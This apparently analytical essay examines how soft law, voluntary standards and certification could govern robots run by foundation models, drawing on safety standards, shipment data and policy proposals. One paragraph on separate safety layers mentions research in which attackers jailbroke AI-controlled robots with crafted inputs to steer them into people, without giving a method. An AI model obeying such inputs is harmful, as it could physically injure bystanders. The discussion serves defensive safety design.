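# Soft law and the pace of foundation models in physical robots

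## The pacing problem, soft law and how a regulatory gap is measured

The pacing problem is the gap between how fast companies develop and deploy a technology and how slowly law and oversight adapt to it. Lawyers have complained about it with railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation and the internet. It now arises with embodied AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine. In practice, this mostly means robots running on foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks. Companies have begun to sell such robots while regulators and standards committees are still working out what makes one safe.

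One proposed remedy is soft law, meaning codes, guidance and private standards that set expectations but that no government can directly enforce. Another is adaptive regulation, meaning binding rules designed to be revised as evidence arrives. Whether either can close the regulatory gap for robots depends on what causes the gap and how it is measured.

### Why law falls behind

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Pacing Project, a research effort that Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert ran at Arizona State University. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) describes two problems that make each other worse. Many statutes are written as if conditions will not change, and the institutions that could update them have slowed down. Its example of the first problem is the US Clean Air Act. In 1990 Congress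 tied a graduated set of requirements for smoggy states to the ozone limit then in force, although the act also required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit periodically. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, and litigation followed.

Legislatures are slow mainly because they can deal with only a small part of what comes before them in a session. They often take up a technical subject only after a disaster, and after passing a law, they may not revisit it for decades. In 1958, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare, Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in animals. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals can cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts refused to let them, and Congress did not amend the law until 1996.

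Agencies exist partly to spare legislatures this work, but in the United States their own procedures have become more burdensome. An agency that wants a binding rule usually has to publish a draft, take public comments, supply supporting analyses and then defend the result in court. Rules can take so much effort that agencies stop writing or updating them, a problem administrative lawyers call ossification. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how agencies turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement instead. Some soft law is therefore a by-product of slow rulemaking rather than a deliberate choice of the better tool.

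Regulators' lack of information is a different kind of cause, because faster rulemaking would not fix it. Dickinson, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that no legislature or agency can gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that a finely tuned rule needs. He also quotes Marchant, who judges that existing agencies "lack the legal authority, expertise, and resources" to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively. An agency that halved its rulemaking time would still write a bad rule if it did not know how often robots fall on people.

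The pace of change is less clear for robots than for software. The Hill's *Is 'soft law' the solution for tech policy problems?* makes the usual comparison between telephones, which took almost 50 years to reach half of US households, and mobile phones, which took only five. Robots may not spread as quickly as mobile phones did. Shaoshan Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, points out that each deployment needs capital, safety certification, site integration and maintenance. But the model inside a robot can change at software speed. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) expects that once the machines are in place, improvements will spread through updates faster than sector-specific institutions can adjust.

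### The Collingridge dilemma

Acting earlier is harder than it looks, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social consequences. By the time bad consequences appear, the technology is so much a part of the economy that "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming", a line Adam Thierer quotes on the blog Technology Liberation Front.

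A hypothetical warehouse robot keeps no record of what its cameras saw before an accident. Adding a recorder is a small design change when the maker has sold only fifty robots, but there is little reason to require it because no accidents have happened yet. By the time the maker has sold fifty thousand and investigators want the recorder, adding it means recalling every robot.

Thierer, who favours light regulation, reads the dilemma as the pacing problem plus an implied remedy, which is to control technologies while they are young. He complains that people who call for such "upstream" governance seldom say what it would involve. That is often true, but the dilemma also supports a more modest proposal. If early rules are likely to be wrong and late rules are likely to be burdensome, it helps to have early rules that are easy to change, which soft law and adaptive regulation are both meant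 to provide.

*"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. Marchant includes private standards, voluntary programmes, professional guidelines, codes of conduct, statements of principle, public-private partnerships and certification schemes. Hard law means statutes, regulations and orders that a government can enforce directly. A ministry's guidance is therefore soft law, while a private standard becomes hard law if a statute obliges companies to follow it. Adaptive regulation is hard law with revision built in, through trials, staged permits, scheduled reviews or expiry dates, and it is legally binding while it is in force.

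### The case for soft law, and what is wrong with it

Hagemann, Skees and Thierer find in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* that soft law has already become the dominant way of governing new technology, at least in the United States. They expect this trend to continue "for better or worse". Their main cases include automated vehicles and commercial drones.

The argument for soft law starts with speed. A standards body or trade association can adopt a document without the procedure that binds an agency, and an agency can also move faster if it issues guidance instead of a rule. But soft law is quick because it isn't binding, which also makes it easy to ignore. Marchant concedes that responsible companies comply while irresponsible ones do not, that some sponsors use a code to look as though they are dealing with a problem, and that the wording is often too vague to check anyone's compliance. Coglianese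 (2021), in *Environmental Soft Law As a Governance Strategy*, looked at three well-known voluntary schemes and concluded that soft law can be quite limited in what it achieves: ISO 14001 for environmental management, sustainable-forest certification, and the LEED standards for energy-efficient buildings. Those schemes are established and have certifiers, so it would be surprising if a new code without certifiers did better. Marchant argues that insurers, business partners and others can enforce soft law indirectly, which is sometimes true but depends on whether they have a reason to do so.

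Soft law ought to have its clearest advantage over a rule like the 1958 food-additive ban when revision is needed, because several organisations can try different approaches at once and drop what fails. But Marchant describes a proliferation of overlapping and perhaps inconsistent AI programmes, and he and the ethicist Wendell Wallach have proposed a committee to coordinate them. The more serious worry is who does the revising. The slow steps in rulemaking are also the ones that let outsiders read the draft, object to it and sue. Dickinson, drawing on the administrative lawyer Thomas McGarity, warns that a shift to informal devices leaves agencies less accountable to the public. Voters have even less influence over an industry code, which its sponsors can loosen quickly.

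Another argument for soft law is that it crosses borders more easily. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Soft law* (2017) describes formal treaties as too resource-intensive to work for most technologies. A private standard has no home jurisdiction, so makers in Shenzhen and Boston can both build to it. The argument is stronger for drafting than for compliance, since there may be no court to enforce the standard. Hard law also reaches further across borders than the argument allows. Liu proposes tying disclosure duties to market access and the place of deployment, so that a foreign supplier must meet them in order to sell.

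The remaining advantage of soft law is that it can make up for what regulators don't know. Engineers at robot companies know things that no agency knows, and a voluntary process can draw on their knowledge without confrontation. The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law* also includes government, academics and non-profit advocacy groups among the contributors. But the people with the most knowledge usually have the most money at stake, which is how capture happens and companies end up controlling the rules they are under. Dickinson makes this criticism of statutes and agencies, where large firms gain a lot from shaping a rule while the public's loss is spread too thinly for anyone to organise around. His reasoning also applies to soft law, if anything with more force when committee seats go to whoever can afford to send an engineer.

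Marchant claims little more for soft law than that it is often the only option available. In *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem*, Marchant (2020) argues that no optimal solution exists and recommends combining several second-best tools, each chosen with the flaws of the others in mind. On that view, comparing particular mixtures of tools is more useful than debating soft law against hard law in general.

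### Whether general law already covers new machines

All of this assumes a regulatory gap, which Dickinson thinks people exaggerate. Negligence, contract and criminal law apply to new machines because they never depended on the details of the old ones. If a company carelessly lets its robot injure a bystander, the bystander can sue even if no statute mentions robots. In Dickinson's history, new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation, which tends to entrench incumbents and suppress experiments. The legal scholar Joshua Fairfield also rejects the idea that law must fall behind technology, writing in *Runaway Technology* that "Law can keep up".

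Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, is more helpful, because she asks when existing law copes and when it doesn't. She retells Oliver Wendell Holmes's joke about the Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns. Quite often a new device needs no law of its own. When there is a real difficulty, she finds that it takes one of four forms:

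- a new activity needs rules made for it, or a ban, or encouragement;
- nobody is sure how the old rules apply;
- the old rules catch too much or too little;
- the old rules rest on a fact that is no longer true.

Someone who says that the law on robots has fallen behind technology might mean any of these, and the remedies differ. A court ruling can clear up uncertainty, for instance, but it cannot easily set up an inspection programme.

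Her railway example shows general law failing at what it is supposed to do well. In 1842 a Massachusetts court held that a railway worker had accepted the risks of the job, partly on the theory that making workers bear the loss was the best way to keep everyone safe. That theory stopped holding once air brakes and automatic couplers put the companies in the best position to prevent accidents, but the liability rules gave them little reason to do so. Of 94,787 new freight cars in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes, and about a third had automatic couplers. In 1893 Congress required safety equipment and barred companies without it from using the assumption-of-risk defence.

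For robots, the strength of the general-law objection depends on whether whoever pays for an accident could have prevented it. That is not obvious, because a foundation-model robot may involve a model developer, a hardware maker, an integrator who installs it and an employer who runs it. Liu expects the upstream companies to hold control while the effects appear at the deployment site. Negligence law does narrow the gap, and Dickinson is right that lawmakers tend to forget it. But it works case by case after somebody has been hurt, so it doesn't give engineers a limit in advance on how close a moving arm may come to a person.

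### The 634 programmes

The broadest evidence on AI soft law is a database from Arizona State University. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant explain that the team built it through a scoping review, which tries to map everything on a subject. They found 634 AI soft-law programmes published between 2001 and 2019 and labelled them with up to 107 variables and themes. Government bodies created 36% of the programmes, and alliances of government, companies and non-profits created another 21%, so AI soft law is broader than self-regulation.

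About 90% of the programmes, some 570 documents, appeared between 2017 and 2019. This supports the claim about speed, at least for publication.

Only about 30% of the programmes, roughly 190 of the 634, publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* (2021), Marchant writes that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure that they delivered what they promised. Even a programme with no outside scrutiny could count as having a mechanism, because the team's categories include internal committees, indicators and internal procedures. Some sponsors may have had unpublished arrangements, but the public cannot rely on those.

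Marchant infers from the minority that soft law works better when it has credible indirect enforcement and people see it as legitimate, as with the stem-cell research standards that leading journals require their authors to follow. That seems plausible, but the database cannot really be used to test it, because it records what programmes contain and not whether anyone obeyed them. It also stops in 2019. Its three most common themes were education and job displacement, transparency and explainability, and ethics, none of which would help a robot maker stop a machine from hitting someone.

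### Liu's three lags

Liu measures elapsed time rather than counting documents as the database does. He defines governance lag as the delay, and the mismatch in capability, between a measurable change in the deployment of embodied AI and an institutional response that can deal with the consequences. He divides this lag into three parts.

- Observational lag is the time it takes for deployments and their effects to become reliably visible. Robot statistics show the difficulty. In 2024 manufacturers worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, but that figure does not reveal how many of the robots use reusable general models, or which tasks they took over.
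- Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response. Liu puts part of it down to institutions built around jobs, firms and single product markets, when robots change tasks within jobs and arrive through a chain of suppliers.
- Distributive lag runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected.

These often follow one another, though Liu says they need not. He also warns that a short delay can mislead, because a sector may respond quickly to the deployments it knows about and still lag badly if only a small share of all deployments is reported.

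Liu counts a response as "substantive" only if it changes an enforceable duty, opens an official review by a regulator or competition authority, starts a funded adjustment scheme, or gets practical help to those affected. A minister's speech or an early round of consultation does not end the gap. Most soft law therefore does not qualify, though Liu does not draw this conclusion himself. A code of conduct changes no enforceable duty, and neither does a voluntary standard until a law adopts it or a regulator acts on it.

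Liu's measure is useful for avoiding the mistake of counting press releases as governance. But it is too strict for finding out whether soft law works, because it settles the question in advance. If every robot maker followed a voluntary standard and injuries fell by half, the regulatory gap would still be growing by Liu's measure.

He also focuses mostly on jobs, wages and market power rather than physical safety. His example of a trigger for official review is a warehouse where robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours in the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. He calls those thresholds illustrative and says there is still little direct data on the deployment of general-model robots. The observational and institutional lags apply well to physical safety, but the distributive lag mostly does not.

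### Four measures

An assessment of a norm should therefore consider time and coverage, as Liu does, but leave open whether the norm must be enforceable in court. Four measures do this reasonably well: lag, coverage, verification, and change in conduct or harm.

Lag is the time between the first commercial deployment of a technology and a usable safety norm for it. A usable norm gives an engineer something to build or test, so a principle such as "robots should be safe" does not count. Dating either end takes some judgement. The lag starts when a robot first works for a paying customer, not when it is demonstrated in a laboratory.

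Coverage is the share of deployers, or of deployed products, that a norm reaches in practice. If five of fifty makers sign a code and those five sell 80% of the robots, the code covers 10% of makers but 80% of robots. The higher figure is the better guide to how many people the code protects. But the makers who didn't sign may well be the ones to worry about, so knowing who they are matters more than either percentage.

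Verification means that someone other than the company that made the promise checks whether the company kept it. An auditor paid by the company counts, although less than an inspector who can arrive unannounced. A company's annual report on its own conduct doesn't count.

Change in conduct or harm is the measure that people care about and the hardest to establish. Full compliance proves little if companies were already doing what the norm requires. Brian Rappert, who worked on codes of conduct for the life sciences and contributed a chapter to the 2011 book by Marchant and colleagues, found that the codes tended to restate existing practice and had largely failed to guide behaviour. He did think that drafting them raised awareness and helped people to coordinate, which are useful effects but very hard to measure. Injuries can rise because there are more robots, so a fair comparison needs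 a rate, such as injuries per million hours of operation, and somebody has to record those hours.

Nanotechnology, drones and automated vehicles have histories long enough to examine in this way, but governments did not assign voluntary schemes and statutes to them at random. Governments tend to choose soft law when a hazard is uncertain or when they fear driving an industry away, and those conditions also affect how companies behave and how much harm is detected. The instruments also overlapped, so if a drone operator was subject to both a voluntary code and binding aviation rules, either or both could have caused a change in its behaviour.

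Some of these harms are also much easier to notice than others. A car crash leaves a wreck and usually a police report, while an illness from inhaled particles could take decades to appear and longer to trace to a product. An absence of reported harm would therefore be weaker evidence of safety for nanomaterials than for automated cars.

*Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) faces a similar difficulty. It draws lessons for AI from environmental technology, nanotechnology, information technology and the life sciences, all fields where people had used soft law, so it has no comparison group without soft law. Liu calls his own historical cases "illustrative rather than predictive", and the same caution applies here. Past cases can show how a mechanism failed, or that it worked at least once under known conditions,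 but not how likely it is to work for robots.

The history of nanotechnology is also easy to overinterpret. Writing for the Carnegie Council in 2021, Marchant recalled that fifteen years earlier some people had insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, and noted that the United States still had no hard law specific to it. This is good evidence that a statute can take a long time to arrive, but it doesn't show whether workers and consumers would have been safer if Congress had passed one.

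## What foundation models change about robots and their safety rules

Robots have had detailed safety rules for decades, so some rules already apply to a robot that runs on a foundation model. But engineers wrote those rules for machines that do a known job in a known place. Of the difficulties Bennett Moses describes, the closest match is an old rule based on a fact that is no longer true, and for robots, several such facts are in doubt at once.

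### How conventional machine safety works

The maker of a factory robot begins by stating its intended use: what the machine will do, where, with what loads and around which people. The maker must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching over a fence to free a jammed part. Engineers then list the hazards, including those that arise during cleaning and repair, and estimate how likely each one is to hurt somebody and how badly. They change the design to remove or reduce the hazards where they can, perhaps by rounding an edge or fitting a weaker motor, and add guards and safety functions for what remains. Warnings and training come last because they depend on people paying attention. The integrator who installs the robot repeats the assessment for the finished workplace, since an arm that is fairly harmless with a suction cup may be dangerous with a blade.

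A safety function is a part of the control system with one protective job. An interlock on a fence gate cuts power to the motors when the gate opens. A laser scanner slows the arm as a person approaches and triggers a protective stop if the person keeps coming. Where people and robots share a space without a fence, a limiter keeps the arm's speed and force low enough that a collision should not injure anyone.

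Safety functions can fail too. A relay's contacts can weld shut, for instance, so that opening the gate no longer cuts the power. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades them on five performance levels, from a (the least reliable) to e. Engineers choose the level based on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. At level d, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour is between one in ten million and one in a million. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, made level d the default for a robot's safety functions.

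A million hours is about 114 years of continuous running, but ten thousand robots working 2,000 hours a year run for 20 million hours between them. If each has one level-d function, the fleet will have between two and twenty dangerous failures of that function a year. A failure is dangerous if the function would not work when someone needed it. Many such failures hurt nobody, because a self-test or an inspection finds the fault before anyone needs the function.

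Performance levels apply to the gate switch, the scanner and the limiter, but the program that steers the arm has never needed one. If a bug in a welding program swings the arm the wrong way, the fence still separates it from the workers. The lack of a performance level is therefore a weak objection to a foundation model, since the program it replaces had none either. The problem is that engineers could write the hazard list only because the old program was narrow and rarely changed.

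### From "clear the table" to a moving arm

A vision-language-action model is a foundation model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Suppose that someone tells a one-armed robot to clear a table with a plate, a half-full glass and a phone on it. In OpenVLA, an open-source model that university and industry researchers released in 2024, the steps would be roughly these:

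1. An image encoder cuts the camera picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. The software splits the instruction into tokens, the word fragments that language models work with, and feeds them into the model together with the image patches.
3. The model outputs seven more tokens. Three stand for a small change in the position of the robot's hand, three for a change in its rotation, and one for how far to open the gripper. Each token picks one of 256 steps. If the range for one direction ran from 2 cm left to 2 cm right, each step would be about 0.16 mm.
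4. Ordinary control software works out which joint angles would put the hand there, and the motor controllers drive the joints towards those angles.
5. The camera takes another picture and the loop starts again, several times a second, until the table is clear or somebody stops the robot.

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe this as treating control like next-token prediction, the way a chatbot produces its next word. Some newer models output a short burst of smooth movement instead of one small step. Others add a second model that first breaks the instruction into written subtasks, such as "pick up the plate". An inspector can read those subtasks, but not the reason the hand moved 3 mm to the left.

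The model learns how to handle an object such as a plate through training, not from a rule written by an engineer. It trains first on images and text from the web, then on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person steering the robot remotely. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando, who works at a Panasonic research centre, notes that even the largest public robot datasets are small compared with the text and images available online. They also lean towards tasks that researchers can record safely and repeatedly. Researchers understandably avoid recording dangerous events, such as a robot dropping boiling water near a toddler, so the data is probably thinnest where mistakes would be worst. The standard benchmarks, Ando adds, rarely make near misses or the refusal of unsafe instructions a main result, so a model can rank highly and still be unfit for use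 in a hospital.

### Where the old assumptions weaken

The instruction leaves open almost everything that a statement of intended use is meant to settle. The next table might have a lit candle or somebody's insulin on it. A maker could narrow the use to plates and cups in a canteen, and the usual method would work again, but the customer would get a dishwashing robot after paying for a general one. Or the maker could write "household tasks", which is accurate but too broad for engineers to analyse. The EU's new Machinery Regulation makes the choice awkward because it bars a machine from acting "beyond its defined task and movement space", as Perlo and colleagues point out.

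Testing also becomes less informative when nobody has specified the behaviour. If an arm repeats one path, engineers can run that path a thousand times before the arm ships and learn a lot about how the next run will go. A learned model may behave differently because the light has changed or because it has rarely encountered that kind of glass. Perlo and colleagues discuss the "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting models trained in simulation to behave as intended in the physical world. They say developers increasingly have to show safety statistically, by recording safe behaviour over many trials, although demonstrating a rate like level d's that way would take millions of hours.

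A developer can also replace the model after testing. Conventional robots are usually changed and reassessed one installation at a time. A robot maker with an internet connection can give ten thousand machines a new model overnight, and any existing certificate then describes a model that none of them is running. Ando lists safety cases for model updates among the problems that existing standards do not solve. Car regulators have already faced a similar problem. Perlo and colleagues mention that China announced rules on over-the-air software updates for vehicles because such updates can conceal defects or contain bugs. But an update can also remove a hazard from every robot overnight. Safety rules should therefore focus on testing before an update, without slowing updates so much that known faults stay in place.

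Responsibility for the analysis is harder to assign when one company trains the model and another builds the machine. The robot maker must assess behaviour that it did not train, and the model supplier may not know how hard the robot's hand can squeeze. Ando notes that the same action label, such as "grasp", means physically different things for a suction gripper and a humanoid arm. Perlo and colleagues ask whether the original manufacturer is still at fault when somebody runs a newly released model on its old hardware, and find no settled answer. But AgiBot and Galbot, two large Chinese makers, develop their own models, according to the market-research firm Counterpoint Research (2026), so for their robots one company has both kinds of information.

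The protective stop has a different weakness, which is that it works only if a machine is safe without power. That is true of most arms bolted to the floor. A two-legged robot has actively controlled stability, meaning it must keep balancing to stay upright and may fall if someone cuts its power. A person who hits the emergency button because the robot is too close could bring it down on themselves. The robot could kneel or sit before switching off, but then its motors, sensors and balancing software have to work during the emergency. In effect they become safety functions, and somebody has to show they are reliable enough.

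The risk of falling doesn't really come from foundation models. A two-legged robot playing back a fixed dance routine will fall just as hard as one running a foundation model, while a wheeled robot with a very general model may not fall at all. Galbot's S1, which Counterpoint Research includes in its discussion of humanoids, has two arms on a wheeled base. Rules about balance and rules about learned behaviour apply to overlapping but different sets of machines, so a standard can solve one problem without addressing the other. The ISO committee now drafting a standard for robots with actively controlled stability has started with balance.

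Engineers also have not settled what should trigger a stop. In Tech Briefs, the roboticist Melonee Wise explains that robots that keep a safe distance stop when a person gets too close, whereas a humanoid is valuable mainly because it goes out and touches things. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a set of slides from the standards body ASTM, Prather includes untrained people among the risks that existing standards overlook. A shopping centre cannot teach its customers where to stand the way a factory can teach its workers.

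*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards. The review also found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

### What a separate safety layer can contain

Engineers would naturally leave the model ungraded, as the welding program was, and put something more reliable between the model and the motors. Ando's version treats the model's output as "a proposal, not a command". The model submits a structured request that specifies the skill it would use, the conditions that must hold first, the limits on speed and force, and what to do if a check fails. The request expires after, say, 500 milliseconds, so the robot doesn't act on an old view of the room. Separate software approves, changes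 or rejects the request, and controllers inside the robot keep the final power to stop it. Large models can run in a data centre, where a delay of seconds is acceptable, but the stop has to work within milliseconds even if the network is down.

This works well for dangers that a simple sensor can measure. A limiter can hold the hand below a set speed whatever the model outputs, and a boundary can keep the arm out of a doorway. Such limits hold even when the model has understood nothing or has been tricked. Perlo and colleagues describe research in which attackers "jailbroke" AI-controlled robots by using crafted inputs to get around the language model's safeguards. They warn that this could let someone deliberately direct a robot to collide with people. A force limit that the model cannot change makes that attack much less dangerous.

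But much of what could go wrong in clearing the table would pass all of these checks. The robot could put the phone into the washing-up water slowly and gently, or hand the steak knife to a child while staying within the speed limit. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict that the glass will slide. Ando calls these semantic hazards, since the danger comes from what the action means in context rather than from the arm's speed or force. He says current standards do not solve them.

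A designer could add rules that depend on recognising what is in the room, such as "never pick up a knife when a child is in the room". The robot would then need another learned model to recognise knives and children, and that model would have much the same weaknesses as the one it supervises. Two models with different training may still catch more mistakes than one, but nobody can simply assign the pair performance level d. The part of the robot that does have a performance level therefore protects people against being crushed or struck and little else. That protection is still worth having, because robots have usually hurt people by crushing or striking them.

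The layer also makes the robot less useful. A robot that must stay slow near people may be too slow to pay for itself, and one that stops whenever someone comes close will stand still for much of a busy afternoon in a shop. Designers will therefore face pressure to loosen the limits. Ando's scheme is a proposal without test results, so it doesn't show how much useful work a robot could do under strict limits.

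### How many robots, and what they do

Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the total for the first three quarters to over 38,000, according to the Russian news site Infox.ru (*Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026). Manufacturers' shares of those shipments changed considerably over the year.

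| Maker | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 43% | 28.8% |
| Unitree | 31% | 26.1% |
| UBTECH | 4.4% | 19.8% |
| Galbot | 5% | 5% |
| Booster Robotics | not in top five | 5.3% |
| Leju Robotics | 2.9% | not in top five |
| Makers outside the top five | 14% | 15% |

All six named makers are Chinese. UBTECH went from about 1,000 robots in six months to roughly 3,200 in three months, partly because of a new line of lifelike robots built to deal with visitors. A company can evidently become one of the largest suppliers in less time than a standards committee needs to agree on a draft. American makers are far behind. According to Fortune (2026), Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, while AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000.

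Other counts show the same trend but different totals. For the first half of 2026, TechNode (2026) reports about 19,100 robots, more than 97% of them from Chinese manufacturers. Gasgoo (2026) cites the research firm IDC's figure of nearly 25,000, of which 77.9% went to customers in China. Estimates for all of 2025 range from just over 13,000 worldwide, in figures used by Fortune, to about 20,000 from Chinese companies alone, in an industry alliance's count on the trade site CNMRA. Nobody can calculate an accident rate with much confidence when the counts for even a completed year differ by about half.

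The alliance also estimates that about 30% of Chinese humanoids went abroad in 2025, with 30% of those going to North America and 25% to Europe. That would be roughly 1,800 robots in North America and 1,500 in Europe. Western regulators therefore still have fairly few robots to deal with and little domestic experience to learn from.

Humanoids are a small but fast-growing part of robotics. Liu cites 295,045 new industrial robots in China in 2024, or 54% of world demand. That implies about 546,000 worldwide, nearly all of them conventional machines.

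Most of them do not do factory work. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment and performance, plus data production and research, made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Service and guidance had about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%. IDC (2026) had earlier put performances, education, data collection and guided tours at more than 85% of deployments. TechNode's figures, which put over 70% in "industrial and commercial applications", seem to conflict with these, but "commercial" may well include a robot that an events company rents out to dance at a shop opening.

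Growth in the third quarter came mainly from services, including shops, amusement parks and public transport. Infox.ru reports that AgiBot could have nearly 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong parks by the end of 2026, and that Galbot's robots in pharmacies have moved from a pilot to regular operation. Use in industry and warehouses was still mostly experimental, but Counterpoint Research expects that to change in the first half of 2027. The firm's earlier *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car-making would account for 72% of installations in 2027. That looks ambitious, since manufacturing and warehousing accounted for only 18% in early 2026.

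None of these counts shows how many of the robots run on foundation models, which is the gap Liu noted, but the robots' uses give some clues. Robots that perform on stage typically follow choreographed routines. In data production, people often steer robots remotely to record demonstrations for training general models, but the robots don't necessarily run on such models themselves. Research laboratories run general models on their robots, but under supervision. That leaves about 8,000 robots that went into service, manufacturing and logistics in the first half of 2026, an unknown share of which were in pilots or did scripted jobs. The number doing paid work under a general model's control is probably well below 8,000, but this is guesswork, and there is no comparable figure for remote operation.

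The figures help in judging how far rules lag behind the technology and which robots they cover. A rule limited to industrial workplaces would have covered fewer than one in five of the humanoids shipped in early 2026. If a rule covered only foundation models, it would miss a two-legged performing robot that runs without one and falls into a crowd. If remote operators do much of the work, a clean safety record might be due more to them than to the software.

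### Mandatory certification or voluntary standards

Perlo and colleagues identify four kinds of risk from embodied AI. Physical risks include accidents and deliberate misuse. Informational risks include robots that record people in their homes or confidently give wrong answers. Economic risks are lost jobs, wider inequality and the concentration of power among robot owners. Social risks include biased treatment, unhealthy attachment to robots and confusion about who is liable. Perlo and colleagues also cite reports that industrial injuries increased after AI-controlled robots arrived. But they were writing in 2025, so those reports provide little evidence about the foundation-model robots now on sale.

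Perlo and colleagues surveyed American, EU and British policy and found the strongest coverage for physical and informational risks, and almost none for economic ones. Even the rules on physical risks mostly concern particular machines. In the United States, a proposed federal programme would have makers of approved automated vehicles disclose how they develop and operate them. Perlo and colleagues call it promising but cannot say which agency would run an equivalent for other robots. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company stand in for the driver. That approach could build on existing motoring law, but home-care robots have no comparable law. The EU's machinery rules cover many more kinds of robot and require that people can correct a machine "at all times". They do not make clear whether, for a machine that acts on its own, this might mean stepping in during a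 movement or sending it a new model a week later.

Perlo and colleagues identify three main gaps in safety policy. No process exists for certifying a robot that can go almost anywhere, and the laboratories that test consumer products are used to checking materials and locking mechanisms. Few reliable tests exist for the robots' behaviour. The rules for monitoring robots after sale are also vague, including those on "black boxes" that record what happened before an accident. Perlo and colleagues call the EU's two retention periods contradictory, because the machinery rules require data about safety-related decisions to be kept for a year and the AI Act requires at least six months. That seems overstated, since a maker who keeps everything for a year satisfies both. A larger limitation is that they chose not to cover China, where most humanoids are made and used.

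They mainly propose that national bodies require robots to pass safety evaluations before anyone can use them in public. Each system would come with a "model card" describing its training, test results and intended settings, and governments could confine it to those settings. Auditors would check the makers, and the requirements would be lighter for a toy than for a driverless limousine. They want these rules to be mandatory because companies have strong incentives to ship quickly, and competition may lead them to neglect safety. They accept that good policy does not always mean more regulation and that some makers might compete on safety, as Apple has on privacy. But they expect voluntary standards to have limited impact because companies can ignore them.

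Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, instead asks the US government in its policy paper to put voluntary standards ahead of "prescriptive regulation". Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, argues that humanoids working beside people must be safe and predictable, but that strict rules can stifle innovation and the United States risks losing technological leadership (The Robot Report, 2026). The company's *Built for the Real World* argues that consensus standards are better than each firm's private practices because they pool experience from across the industry. Agility Robotics also testified to the US Senate that starting in controlled workplaces is the fastest and most responsible way to learn, and that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data".

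Agility has an obvious interest here. One of its employees leads the project to write the ISO standard for balancing robots, so a policy of voluntary standards depends partly on Agility. The company may still be right, since few people outside such firms have much experience of how humanoids fall, but its interest is a reason for someone else to check the result.

The two positions are closer than they look. Perlo and colleagues also want industry-led standards, which they think can provide clarity while legislation catches up. Agility advertises that Digit has approval from a testing laboratory recognised by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety regulator, and presents this outside check as something that has helped it expand. They disagree mainly about whether a company that skips the check should still be free to sell its robots.

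Agility has the stronger argument on timing. Perlo and colleagues concede that few suitable benchmarks exist, so a government that made certification compulsory now would need tests that nobody has written yet. A poor test could be worse than none if it reassured buyers or locked in the designs that happened to pass. But makers can already act on some of Perlo and colleagues' proposal, by stating which settings they designed a robot for and keeping a record of what its sensors detected before an accident.

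Agility's case for patience depends on robots staying in controlled workplaces while engineers learn. Agility keeps Digit in logistics sites and, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*, aims to have robots that can work close to people commercially available in early 2027. But the companies that ship most of the world's humanoids already have robots in amusement parks and shops. A voluntary standard for warehouses would do little for visitors there, and a company that has already put its robots among the public has less reason than Agility to wait for a standard.

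## Voluntary reporting to regulators

Companies with robots in shops and amusement parks know how often the machines fall over and how many have a person steering them remotely. Regulators mostly lack this information, and the simplest way to get it is to ask. Under a voluntary reporting scheme, an agency invites companies to send in what they know about a new product, then uses the answers to decide whether it needs a rule and what the rule should require. The agency needs no new law to do this, and it avoids committing to a rule while it still knows very little. Reports don't make a product safer by themselves, so the scheme succeeds only if the agency learns enough to act and then acts.

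### What a company gains and loses by reporting

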